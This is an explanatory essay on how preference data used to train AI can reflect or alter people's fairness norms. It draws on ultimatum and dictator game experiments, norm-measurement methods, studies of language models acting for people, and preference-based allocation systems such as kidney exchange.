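# How training AI with human choices reflects and changes people's fairness norms

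## Fairness games and how AI systems learn from people's choices

Many AI systems learn how to behave from the people who use or test them. Developers record what those people choose, how they rate an answer or which of two answers they prefer, and then train the system to match. When people decide who gets money, help or blame, the records also partly reflect what they consider fair.

Suppose a stranger has $10 to divide and offers a woman $3. If she accepts, he keeps the other $7; if she refuses, neither of them gets anything. She accepts. Later she gets the same offer, but this time she knows that an AI is learning from her answer, and she refuses. Which answer shows what she thinks is fair?

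In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) found that people who knew their answers would train an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 out of $10 than people who had heard nothing about training. They compared separate groups and did not test whether the same person's choices changed after learning about the training.

### Two games about splitting money

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982. According to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), Güth wanted the simplest bargaining model he could find, without the influences of face-to-face conversation, such as a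 player's good looks or the players already knowing each other.

The proposer keeps x and offers y, which add up to the whole sum p. The responder's answer d is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the proposer earns d·x and the responder earns d·y. A responder who cares only about her own money says yes to any y above zero, since refusing earns her nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount the rules allow. If offers must be in whole dollars, he offers $1 and keeps $9. Economists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last move and works back to the first.

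Other outcomes can also be stable. If a responder will take nothing below $5 and the proposer offers exactly $5, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that any offer equal to the responder's acceptance threshold, the lowest offer she will accept, is an equilibrium of this kind. Backward induction rules out most of these equilibria because a responder who wants only money would not carry out her threat to refuse a lower offer. If she were offered $3, refusing it would only make her poorer.

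In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other cannot reject it. A player who wants only to make the most money keeps everything.

People do not play either game like this. Across the meta-analyses Schank and Miller compile, the average ultimatum offer is 41.5% of the sum, and the most common offer is half. Fewer than 4% of offers are as low as a tenth. Responders' average threshold for accepting is 27.1%, and they reject 16% of offers. Rejections become gradually less common as offers rise, whereas the self-interest prediction is that they stop as soon as offers rise above the very lowest. Güth and Kocher put acceptance near zero for offers not far below 20% of the sum.

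On those averages, the woman's $3 is 29 cents above the threshold. Thresholds differ a great deal from person to person, so the average is a poor guide to her own threshold, but it does explain why $3 of $10 is a useful offer to study, because it is close to the point where many people could either accept or reject.

Dictators also give, but less than proposers do. Across many experiments, they give a little more than a quarter of the sum on average, and roughly a third give nothing. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) takes this gap as a sign that proposers are not only being kind, but also raise their offers because they expect low ones to be rejected. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often real responders refuse, offers of around 40% or half earn proposers the most. For example, if an even split of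 $10 is always accepted, it earns the proposer $5, so offering $3 and keeping $7 earns more on average only if responders accept more than five times in seven, or about 71% of the time.

Another result makes it hard to treat any fixed percentage as the fair one. Polachek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in villages in Northeast India, with 916 participants and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Responders became less likely to reject low offers as the sum grew, probably because refusing meant giving up more money, not because a small share became fairer.

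The other result concerns where the money comes from. In most experiments, participants are given the money, and an even split looks natural. Güth and Kocher describe what happened when experimenters instead auctioned off the two roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, even splits almost disappeared, and offers settled near a third of the total. In that setting, an offer much like the woman's $3 could seem fair.

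### What it costs to say no

When the woman rejects the offer, she gives up $3 and the proposer loses $7. Her refusal is an example of costly punishment, which means giving up one's own money to make someone who acted unfairly lose theirs. The cost to her depends on the offer. Rejecting $1 would cost her $1 and the proposer $9, while rejecting $5 would cost each of them $5. Güth and Kocher compare rejection to burning money, which is apt because neither player gets any of the $10. Neither self-interest nor a wish to maximize the two players' combined money can explain the rejection.

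Some researchers prefer to call the rejection of unfair offers "altruistic punishment" because they think a punished proposer will treat the next person better. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested this by having adults with a record of extraordinary altruism play as responders. If rejection were altruistic, these adults should have rejected more unfair offers than the comparison group. They did not, and the researchers concluded that "costly punishment" is the safer term.

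*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) covers experiments in 15 populations, chosen to get beyond the students in industrialized countries who make up most samples. In all 15, people showed some willingness to punish at their own expense as the other player's behaviour became more unequal. How much they punished differed so widely that no single rejection rate could represent how people everywhere view a $3 offer.

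Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, whatever the responder's motive. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* sets out two main accounts of that motive. In the first, responders care about what other people get, and rejection is a sensible way to act on that. They may want bad behaviour punished, or they may feel inequity aversion, meaning that they dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. In the second, a low offer makes people angry, and the anger overrides their judgement of what they want.

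In a variant called the impunity game, the responder can refuse her own share, but the proposer keeps his regardless. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026) reviews studies in which people reject unfair offers least often in this version. Evidently they care whether their refusal affects the proposer. This fits a taste for punishment and inequity aversion equally well, since refusing $3 while the proposer keeps $7 doesn't punish him and widens the gap between them.

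### Four things an answer can express

Fully explaining people's motives in the ordinary game still wouldn't answer the opening question, because the woman's second answer had an audience that her first did not. She might have been expressing any of at least four things, and each needs its own name.

She may say yes in the ordinary game because she prefers the outcome in which she gets $3 to the one in which she gets nothing, even if he gets $7. This preference need not be selfish, since she may care about his money as well as her own.

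A personal fairness judgement is what an individual thinks is fair, whatever others think or do. She can think a $3 offer is unfair and still accept it because she needs the money or doesn't want to fight over it. Accepting an offer is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks it fair. Rejecting an offer is better evidence that she thinks it unfair, since she gives up money to do it, but it is far from conclusive. Chowdhury and colleagues list spite and a bad mood among the reasons responders refuse.

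She may also have been following a social norm, which is what people in a group believe that others do and approve of in a given situation. Perhaps she sees nothing wrong with a 70–30 split herself but believes that people around her would not accept it. Other people do seem to influence responders. In one study that Chowdhury and colleagues review, the lowest offer people would take depended on the offers they expected, and a meta-analysis they cite found that responders rejected more unfair offers when they thought others would be watching.

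Her answer may also reflect how she wants a machine to act, but only when she knows that a system is learning from it. She is then partly teaching the system, and what she tries to teach depends on how she thinks it will use her answer. If the AI is going to make offers, its developers can learn from her rejection that $3 fails and that it should offer more. If the AI is going to play as a responder and copy her, the same rejection trains it to turn down money. In their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues told participants that an AI would learn from their choices but did not explain how, so each participant had to guess.

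All four would usually lead someone to accept an offer of $5, but at $3 they can lead to different answers. A fairly simple explanation of the woman's two answers is that she thought the offer unfair both times, but took the money when only money was at stake and refused it when she could also influence a machine. If so, her judgement of fairness never changed, and only her second answer showed it. But she may instead have had no settled view until the mention of an AI made her think about it, or she may have been happy with $3 herself and wanted machines to meet a higher standard than people. We can't tell which explanation is right from two answers by one person.

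### From answers to scores

Developers have to turn answers like hers into something a computer can learn from. The most direct way is to record people's choices, such as which film they play or which offers they refuse, and train the system to predict or imitate them. Another way is to ask for ratings, say from one to five. Ratings carry more detail than a yes or no, but people use the scale differently, so one person's four may mean the same as another's three.

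Pairwise comparisons get around the nuisance. People see two options, or two draft answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to a large pile of such picks and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. To get from picks to scores they commonly use a logistic choice model, which in this setting often goes by the name Bradley–Terry. It gives every option a score s and sets the chance that a person picks A over B at

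P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

When the two options have equal scores, the chance of choosing A is one half. As A's score rises above the other's, the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the model allows for slips and changes of mind. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

Accepting and rejecting an offer are two options like any others, so the woman's game will do for an example. Suppose that 100 people face the $3 offer in the ordinary game, and that 75 accept and 25 reject (the numbers are invented). Write g for the score of accepting minus the score of rejecting, and P for the chance of accepting, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The developer looks for the g that makes these 100 answers most probable, which means maximising

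75 · ln(P) + 25 · ln(1 − P)

The maximum is where P equals the observed share, 0.75, which gives a gap of g = ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Accepting therefore scores about 1.10 points higher than rejecting, and a system trained on that score will lean towards taking the $3.

The score of 1.10 leaves out much about people's choices. It would be the same if each of the 100 people tended to accept three times in four, or if 75 of them would always accept and 25 never would. It also doesn't show whether people accepted because of a preference, a fairness judgement or a norm.

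The usual reading of such a score also assumes that recording people's choices doesn't change the preferences behind them. The formula has a term for each option but none for whether the person knows that an AI is learning. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) describe this as the assumption that training data are unbiased, and they call it invalid based on five studies. Their later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), examines whether people who change their choices are intuitively following social norms or deliberately calculating.

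To see what happens if the assumption fails, suppose another 100 people face the same $3 offer, knowing that their answers train an AI, and only 40 accept. The gap becomes ln(40/60), or about −0.41, so rejecting now has the higher score. The first group shows the baseline behaviour, which is what people do in the same task when no AI training is mentioned. The difference between the groups is the training effect, here a drop of 35 percentage points in acceptance and about 1.5 in the score gap.

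A developer who has answers only from the second group cannot tell how much of the −0.41 was there beforehand and how much the recording added. Collecting more answers of the same kind will not help. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of people, but an influence that shifts most of them in the same direction stays in the average. Isolating the recording's effect requires a comparison group that doesn't know about any training, which everyday training data seldom include.

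A developer might still prefer to learn from the second score if the goal is a machine that divides money the way people want machines to. But that score would mislead a developer trying to predict what people will accept from each other.

Researchers can interpret this kind of feedback in four ways. It may record norms that people already hold, or people may use it to teach the machine a stricter norm than they follow themselves. What they teach may depend on their own stake in what the machine later does. Or giving the feedback may change the trainers, so that the woman who turned down $3 because she was training an AI keeps turning it down after the training ends.

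## How fairness norms are measured

Researchers measure behaviour, personal fairness judgements and social norms with different tools, and a result about one can't simply replace a result about another.

### What people do with money

The simplest measure is the rejection rate, the share of responders who turn down an offer of a given size. A responder who rejects an offer gives up real money, but she answers only the offer she gets. Very low offers are rare, so researchers who let people play freely collect few responses to them.

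Experimenters can instead ask each responder, before she sees any offer, for the smallest amount she would accept, and then apply her answer to whatever offer arrives. This gives an acceptance threshold for every responder and shows how she would answer even offers that nobody makes. Money is still at stake, but a responder who calmly names $2 as her limit might feel differently when someone offers it. The method also assumes that anyone who would accept $3 would accept every larger amount, so it cannot identify people who would refuse an offer because it is too generous.

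A threshold becomes more informative with a theory of what lies behind it. The best-known one comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), who suppose that some people care about equity as well as money. For two players, if m is a person's own money and o is the other player's, her satisfaction with an outcome is

U = m − a · max(o − m, 0) − b · max(m − o, 0)

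For each dollar of the gap, a measures how much she dislikes being behind, and b measures how much she dislikes being ahead. The theory assumes b is no larger than a and less than 1, so being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, and nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

Suppose a proposer offers her y dollars out of $10, with y below 5. She would get y, he would get 10 − y, and she would be behind by 10 − 2y. Accepting is worth y − a(10 − 2y) to her. Rejecting is worth zero, since both get nothing and there is no gap. She accepts if

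y − a(10 − 2y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to y ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a)

Her threshold is 5/2, or $2.50, when a = 0.5, 10/3, or about $3.33, when a = 1, and 20/5, or $4.00, when a = 2. It never reaches $5, however strongly she dislikes being behind, because a $5 offer gives both players the same amount.

The formula can also be used to estimate a from a person's choices. At an offer of $3 the dividing line is a = 0.75, so if a woman accepts $3 in the ordinary game but refuses it when an AI is learning, her a would seem to have risen from below 0.75 to above it. That conclusion is suspect because a is the only value in the formula that can account for the change. Refusing in order to teach the AI would produce the same estimate as a stronger dislike of getting less than the other player.

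The same threshold can have another explanation even when no AI is involved. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg supposes that people get angry at anyone who fails to show a minimum of altruism. He argues that this assumption explains the results of ultimatum and dictator games, including the large share of even splits, with more plausible parameter values than Fehr and Schmidt's model needs.

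A responder also has a personal grievance, so it is hard to tell whether she is defending a shared standard or retaliating. Third-party punishment is meant to avoid this problem. A third person watches a dictator divide money with someone else and can pay, for example, $1 to take $3 away from the dictator. She has lost nothing, so her paying is better evidence that she thinks he broke a rule. The measure still misses any norm that people believe in but won't pay to enforce. If punishing became more expensive, people would probably punish less without thinking any better of the dictator.

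All of these measures infer a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), think this is why economists had mostly used norms to explain odd results after the fact and had seldom used them to make predictions. To predict behaviour from a norm, economists needed to measure the norm separately from the behaviour.

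### What people say, and what they think others would say

Researchers can ask people directly how fair a split is. Of the available measures, these ratings come closest to a personal fairness judgement, and they can identify people who think a $3 offer is unfair but accept it anyway. However, people lose no money by calling a split unfair, so they can present themselves as more principled than they are. Ratings also don't show whether people think anyone else agrees with them.

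The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes beliefs about what other people do from beliefs about what they think one should do. Someone may believe that everyone disapproves of keeping the whole $10, but that most people do it when they get the chance. Researchers can check a guess about behaviour against real choices. To measure beliefs about approval, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao used a two-stage method, which *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) describes and adapts. One group says what it considers appropriate, and a second group guesses the first group's most common answer. Experimenters can pay only the second group for being right, because the first group's opinions have no right answer.

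The Krupka–Weber task measures norms in one stage. Participants read a description of a game they won't play, with a list of every action open to the player. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might all have chosen it just to match one another.

At the end, the experimenters draw one action at random and find the rating that most people in the session gave it. Everyone who chose that rating gets a bonus. In the original study, the bonus was $5 or $10, on top of $7 for turning up. A participant who sees nothing wrong with a 70–30 split therefore does best to report the rating she expects most of the others to give, even if she disagrees with it.

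The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and their average across raters is the action's social appropriateness. For example, when a dictator with $10 gave away $3, 8% of raters called it very inappropriate, 62% somewhat inappropriate, 26% somewhat appropriate and 4% very appropriate. The average was about −0.16, which indicates mild disapproval. Giving nothing scored −0.80 and giving half scored 0.87.

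A social norm involves both what people approve of and what they do, and the task measures only approval. In Krupka and Weber's data, 83% of raters called an even split very appropriate, but of 52 other people who played the game as dictators, only 8 split the money evenly. A researcher who looked only at what people do would have inferred a very different norm.

Who does the rating seems to matter little. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) got similar ratings of giving in the dictator game whether they asked dictators, recipients or people with no stake in it.

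A more serious worry is that participants may misunderstand the task. They are told to rate what is appropriate, but they earn a bonus for matching other people's ratings. When Huffman and colleagues repeated the task with an online American sample, about half of the participants misunderstood it at first. Their ratings were still close to the original ones, and paying for correct guesses made no detectable difference.

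The same study found that the task may understate differences between norms. Krupka and Weber had compared the ordinary dictator game with a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. The possible final splits are identical, but raters thought worse of a dictator who reached an unequal one by taking. Huffman and colleagues found the same pattern with every method they tried. For splits that favoured the dictator, the gap in ratings was about 0.22 points with the Krupka–Weber task and 0.43 when people gave their own ratings of what was socially appropriate. One possible reason is that people who are unsure what others will guess judge only the final split, which is the same in both versions.

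Direct ratings also predicted the dictators' choices slightly better. Huffman and colleagues still advise caution with them where people disagree about the norm, because a rater's own opinion may then affect the rating. This may well apply to views about AI.

### Norms for language models that act for people

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the Krupka–Weber task to test whether people apply the same norms to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT) as to the person it acts for. They ran two studies with a total of 2,658 people and preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

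In the first study, 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven whole-pound ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. About half read that a person would decide the split, and the rest read that the person had handed the decision to a language model. Participants earned £0.75, plus £0.50 if their rating of a randomly drawn split matched the most common answer among people who had read the same version.

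Niszczota and Antoniou found that an even split had the highest average rating whether a person or the model decided, although they had expected people to want a more generous split from the model. The most common response was also the same in both cases. The estimated difference between the highest-rated splits was £0 (95% confidence interval £0 to £0).

However, people rated eight of the eleven splits, from giving £0 to giving £7, as less appropriate when the model made them. The regression estimates put the even split's rating about 0.20 points lower, down from roughly 0.78 to 0.58, still well above giving £6, at about 0.40. A fall of 0.20 is modest but not trivial, equivalent to three in ten people lowering their answer by one category.

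The drop was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. Niszczota and Antoniou measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from one group is higher than a random rating from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Delta was −0.163 for gifts of £0 to £4 and −0.047 for gifts of £6 to £10. The difference was 0.116, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.183.

This result is hard to interpret because the instructions described the model as receiving the £10 and keeping whatever it did not give away. Some participants may have objected to a machine ending up with money rather than to its decision on someone's behalf. That would help explain why people picked giving away all £10 as the most appropriate choice nearly twice as often for the model as for a person.

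The second study used the ultimatum game and asked 1,505 people in the United States to rate how appropriate it would be for the responder to reject each offer out of $10. One group read about two humans, another about a model making the offer to a human, and another about a human making the offer to a model that answered for someone else. The table shows how the average rating changed when a model took one of the roles.

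| Amount given or offered | Model makes the dictator split | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

Overall, people approved more of rejecting an offer when it came from a model, but the increase was statistically reliable only for offers of $6 or more, where it was about 0.12 to 0.17 points. Cliff's delta was 0.109 for these generous offers and −0.012 for offers of $4 or less, a difference of 0.121 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.204). People still thought it inappropriate to reject a generous offer from a model, but less so than when the offer came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model that gives away $8 of someone's $10 seems unfair to the person it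 is acting for.

In the regression estimates, rejecting a $3 offer scored about 0.17, slightly on the appropriate side, whether the offer came from another human or a model. So there is no sign here that people feel freer to punish a model than a person for a low offer.

People also did not object when a model rejected offers. Their ratings did not differ reliably between model and human responders, either overall (p = 0.171) or for any single offer. Cliff's delta was −0.043 for low offers and 0.016 for high ones. These results do not prove that the norm is identical for both. For an offer of nothing, the 95% interval ran from −0.20 to −0.01 before the correction for testing eleven offers at once, so people could still moderately disapprove of a model that refuses.

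### When behaviour moves and the norm may not have

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) measured how about 2,900 people behaved in five games. In these games, ChatGPT sometimes decided in place of the other participant, who still received the money. Roughly 1,900 of the people made separate decisions for when a human partner was deciding and when ChatGPT was.

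In the ultimatum game, people offered 4.81 units out of 10 when a human would answer and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. As responders, they set an average threshold of 4.12 for human offers and 4.17 for ChatGPT's. That difference is statistically significant but tiny. (Both thresholds are far above the 27.1% average from earlier research, which is a reason to compare thresholds within a study and not across studies.)

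Results in the other games moved in the same direction. When ChatGPT decided for the partner, the share of people who trusted the partner with money fell from 74% to 62%. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects. It fell from 76% to 70% in the stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if the other player cooperates too.

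In the last game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five. The share who chose Earth, the most common answer, dropped from 69% to 60%. This choice does not involve fairness, so the drop most likely happened because people were less sure what ChatGPT would choose. If expectations alone can change behaviour that much, they could also affect offers in the ultimatum game. A proposer who thinks ChatGPT will accept almost anything has a reason to offer less, even if she considers a low offer just as improper as before. ChatGPT did in fact accept lower offers than people did. Participants also reported caring less about equality when the AI decided, so the lower offers may have more than one cause.

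Dvorak and colleagues can't settle this from their data because they didn't ask people to rate the appropriateness of the splits. Their only question about appropriateness was about handing a decision to the AI, which people thought was broadly acceptable.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because people can set slightly higher thresholds for a machine without believing that others approve of doing so. The studies also differ in country and date, and Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. Experiments with real play have also had conflicting results. Niszczota and Antoniou cite one in which people reacted more negatively to low offers from a human than to the same offers from a computer, and another in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a human.

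Krupka and Weber's own experiment is the clearest case of behaviour changing while the most approved action stays the same. In it, 52 people played the ordinary dictator game and 54 played the version that allows taking. Raters approved of the even split most in both games. Among dictators who left the other person with no more than half, 17% split evenly in the ordinary game and 37% did in the taking version. Fehr and Schmidt's theory, which considers only final amounts, predicts no difference between the two games.

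To explain it, Krupka and Weber treat each choice as a trade between money and approval:

u = β · money + γ · appropriateness

The dictators' choices gave estimated weights of 0.656 on each dollar (β) and 1.858 on each point of appropriateness (γ), so one point was worth 1.858/0.656, or about $2.83. In the ordinary game, an even split scores 0.87 and keeping everything scores −0.80, a difference of 1.67 points. That is worth about $4.73, slightly less than the $5 a dictator gains by keeping everything. In the taking version, the scores are 0.93 and −0.90, and the difference of 1.83 points is worth about $5.18, slightly more than $5. The top-rated action is the same in both versions, but the alternatives are less acceptable in the taking version, which is enough to change some people's choices. Sixteen dictators left the other person with nothing in each version, while the number who split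 evenly rose from 8 in the ordinary game to 18 in the taking version.

Whether that counts as a change of norm depends on the definition. Niszczota and Antoniou define the social norm as the most approved action, so they report that it did not change while approval of the other actions shifted. Krupka and Weber define the norm as the whole set of ratings, and by that definition the norms for giving and taking differ. The broader definition is more useful here because the ratings below the highest were the ones that predicted what people did.

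Behaviour can also change when none of those ratings do. In another dictator game that Krupka and Weber reanalysed, dictators could leave with the $10 without the other person ever learning that there had been a game. Raters judged the splits themselves almost exactly as before, but average giving fell by about half because dictators had a more acceptable way to keep the money. Raters scored leaving at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping everything in the ordinary game.

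The weight that people put on approval can also change, which can lead them to refuse an offer even if the norm stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rejecting $3 is half a point more appropriate than accepting it, and that the woman values a point of appropriateness at $4. Approval is then worth $2 to her, so she takes the $3. If she cares more about acting appropriately when an AI is learning, and values a point at $7, approval is worth $3.50 and she refuses. She would also refuse if she still valued a point at $4 but the norm had changed so that the gap in appropriateness was 0.9 points, because approval would then be worth $3.60.

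### What would show that a norm has changed

Both experiments with language models concern decisions made by a machine, and participants were not told that they were training one. Rejection rates under AI training, covered in a later section, measure behaviour. To show that the training had also changed a norm, a study would need ratings of both accepting and rejecting every offer, not just the most approved action. It would need these ratings from people who had trained an AI and from a comparison group that had not.

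It would also matter which game people rated. They might think it more appropriate to reject an offer of $3 when an AI is learning from their answer, without changing their view of an ordinary game between two strangers. They would then have one norm for training and another for everyday dealings, and training might not have changed either one. Testing whether training altered their norms would therefore require ratings of the ordinary game.

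In the usual Krupka–Weber task, participants earn a bonus for matching the answers of others in their own session or condition. If those others have also trained an AI, higher ratings for rejection might only mean that each trainer expects the rest to have become stricter. Researchers could pay some trainers to guess the answers of people who were not involved in the training, to test whether the trainers' beliefs about the wider group had changed. If those beliefs had changed but the wider group's own answers had not, the trainers would be mistaken about the wider group's norm.

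The study should ask participants separately what they think is fair and what they expect others to do, since either could change without a change in what others approve of. Krupka and Weber also took their ratings from people who never played the game. There is good reason to do the same with at least part of the sample, because someone who has just given up $3 by refusing an offer has a motive to say that refusing was proper.

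Finally, the study would need many participants. Niszczota and Antoniou planned for about 500 people per group to detect effects that count as small by the usual standards, and the Krupka–Weber task seems to shrink differences. A study of 60 people that found no change in the ratings would be weak evidence that the norm had not changed.

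## The view that feedback records norms people already hold

On the simplest view, people's answers are measurements of a norm about sharing that the group already held before any developer asked for feedback. Each answer reflects that norm with some error. One person misreads the offer, another is in a bad mood, and a third accepts an offer she would normally refuse. These errors go in both directions, so they should largely cancel out over many answers.

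If each answer is the norm plus an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers typically misses the norm by about σ/√n. For example, if the lowest offers people will accept out of $10 vary around their group's norm with a standard deviation of $1.50 (an invented figure), the average of 100 answers would typically miss the norm by about 15 cents, and the average of 10,000 by about 1.5 cents.

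The patterns in offers and rejections suggest that people don't answer at random. If the view is right, people should also give much the same answers when asked again, and groups that live by different norms should give different answers.

### Do people answer the same way twice?

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) reports an experiment that brought the same students into a Zurich laboratory in February and May 2010. In each session, the students made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In 39 they picked a division, and in the other 78 they said what they would pick if the stranger had first treated them kindly or unkindly. The cost of raising or lowering what the stranger received varied from choice to choice, which let the researchers estimate how much each student cared about the stranger's payment.

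Of the 200 students who came in February, 174 returned. The researchers dropped 14 whose choices were too erratic to analyse, so the remaining 160 probably look a little steadier than students in general.

A statistical model then sorted the students into types that were not defined in advance, none of which was purely selfish. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents to give the other person an extra dollar when they were ahead and 7 cents when they were behind. Strong altruists, a little under 40%, would pay 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind. The remaining tenth or so cared little about the other person's income when they were ahead, but would pay to reduce it when they were behind.

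In May, 121 of the 160 students (76%) fell into the same type as in February. If the two classifications had been unrelated, with the same proportions of each type, about 42% would have matched by chance. The types therefore reflect more than chance, although almost one student in four changed type. The size of each type and most of its estimated preferences barely changed, and that stability matters more to a developer who wants to know about the group.

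The wish to reward kindness was the least stable preference. Membership of the smallest type, people who will pay to make a richer partner poorer, was also unstable. Only 56.5% of the students in that group in May had been in it in February. This is a problem for research on rejected offers, because people of this type are the most likely to refuse $3.

The types also helped predict students' behavior in a different game, in which one player could trust another to share money instead of keeping it all. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic details explained 5.9% of the variation in trustworthiness. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding estimates for each individual student raised it only to 37.4%. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that the types average out noise that the individual estimates partly fit, which would support the case for averaging.

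But they also found that a single average for everybody was misleading. The average student put a positive value on the other person's money in every situation and so should never have paid to reduce it, but up to a fifth of the students did. In the ultimatum game, a minority like this can make selfish proposers offer more, because proposers don't know who they are facing. An average meant to describe a norm may therefore hide the people who enforce it.

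### Whose norm gets recorded

Students at European and American universities are a poor sample for testing whether norms differ. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries, with stakes worth at least a day's local wages. The average offer is usually about 40% of the sum, but in these societies it ranged from about a quarter among the Quichua and the Machiguenga in the Amazon to 57% in Lamalera, Indonesia.

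Responders differed at least as much. The table shows five of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Rejections of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

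The Tsimane accepted every offer, even though nearly half of the offers were 30% or less. The Gnau and the neighbouring Au rejected offers above 50% about as often as offers below 50%, a pattern that acceptance thresholds would not show.

Some of these samples are tiny, so the fractions in the last column are rough, but the overall pattern supports the idea that answers reflect local norms. Differences between societies explained a substantial part of how people played, while age, sex and other individual traits had no consistent explanatory value. People tended to be more generous and cooperative in societies where they dealt more with markets and gained more from working together. Henrich and colleagues also report that play often resembled the way people dealt with one another in everyday life.

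The same differences create a problem for a developer. Suppose she trains a machine to answer offers of 20% or less, using the Hadza and Tsimane rejection rates in the table. If nine in ten of the training answers come from Hadza responders, the machine learns to reject about 39% of such offers, compared with about 4% if nine in ten come from Tsimane responders. An equal mix gives 21%, which matches neither group's rate.

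A larger sample makes each of these numbers more precise, but it doesn't determine which mix the developer should use. Picking one people and sampling it well isn't enough either, because offers can vary within a people. Among the Hadza, the average offer was 40% in a big camp and 27% in small camps. The developer has to decide whose norm she wants before she starts averaging. If she recruits whoever is cheapest to reach, she chooses a norm without considering whether it is the one she wants.

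### Two systems built from people's judgements

In the late 2010s, two groups of researchers in the United States turned people's judgements of fairness into working rules for dividing scarce goods. The groups differed greatly in whom they asked.

The first project concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients with a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses public opinion to choose between them.

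They began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which facts about a patient a kidney allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came first, followed by behaviour that affects health and then general health. Another 289 people compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each participant saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

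Freedman and colleagues fitted the logistic choice model to these 8,092 choices. The model gives each patient a score, and the chance of picking one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The highest-scoring patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would prefer the healthy patient. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

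The adapted algorithm first found the largest number of transplants possible that day, then chose the highest-scoring set of matches that reached that number. Public opinion could therefore never reduce the number of transplants in a round. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with the scores, the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked ones. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

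When Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results were nearly the same. A mistake in the scores therefore does little harm unless it puts two patients in the wrong order. They nevertheless advised against using their scores in a real exchange, which they thought should involve patients, donors and surgeons.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did consult the people involved. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations that feed people. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives, so someone had to decide how much extra driving to accept.

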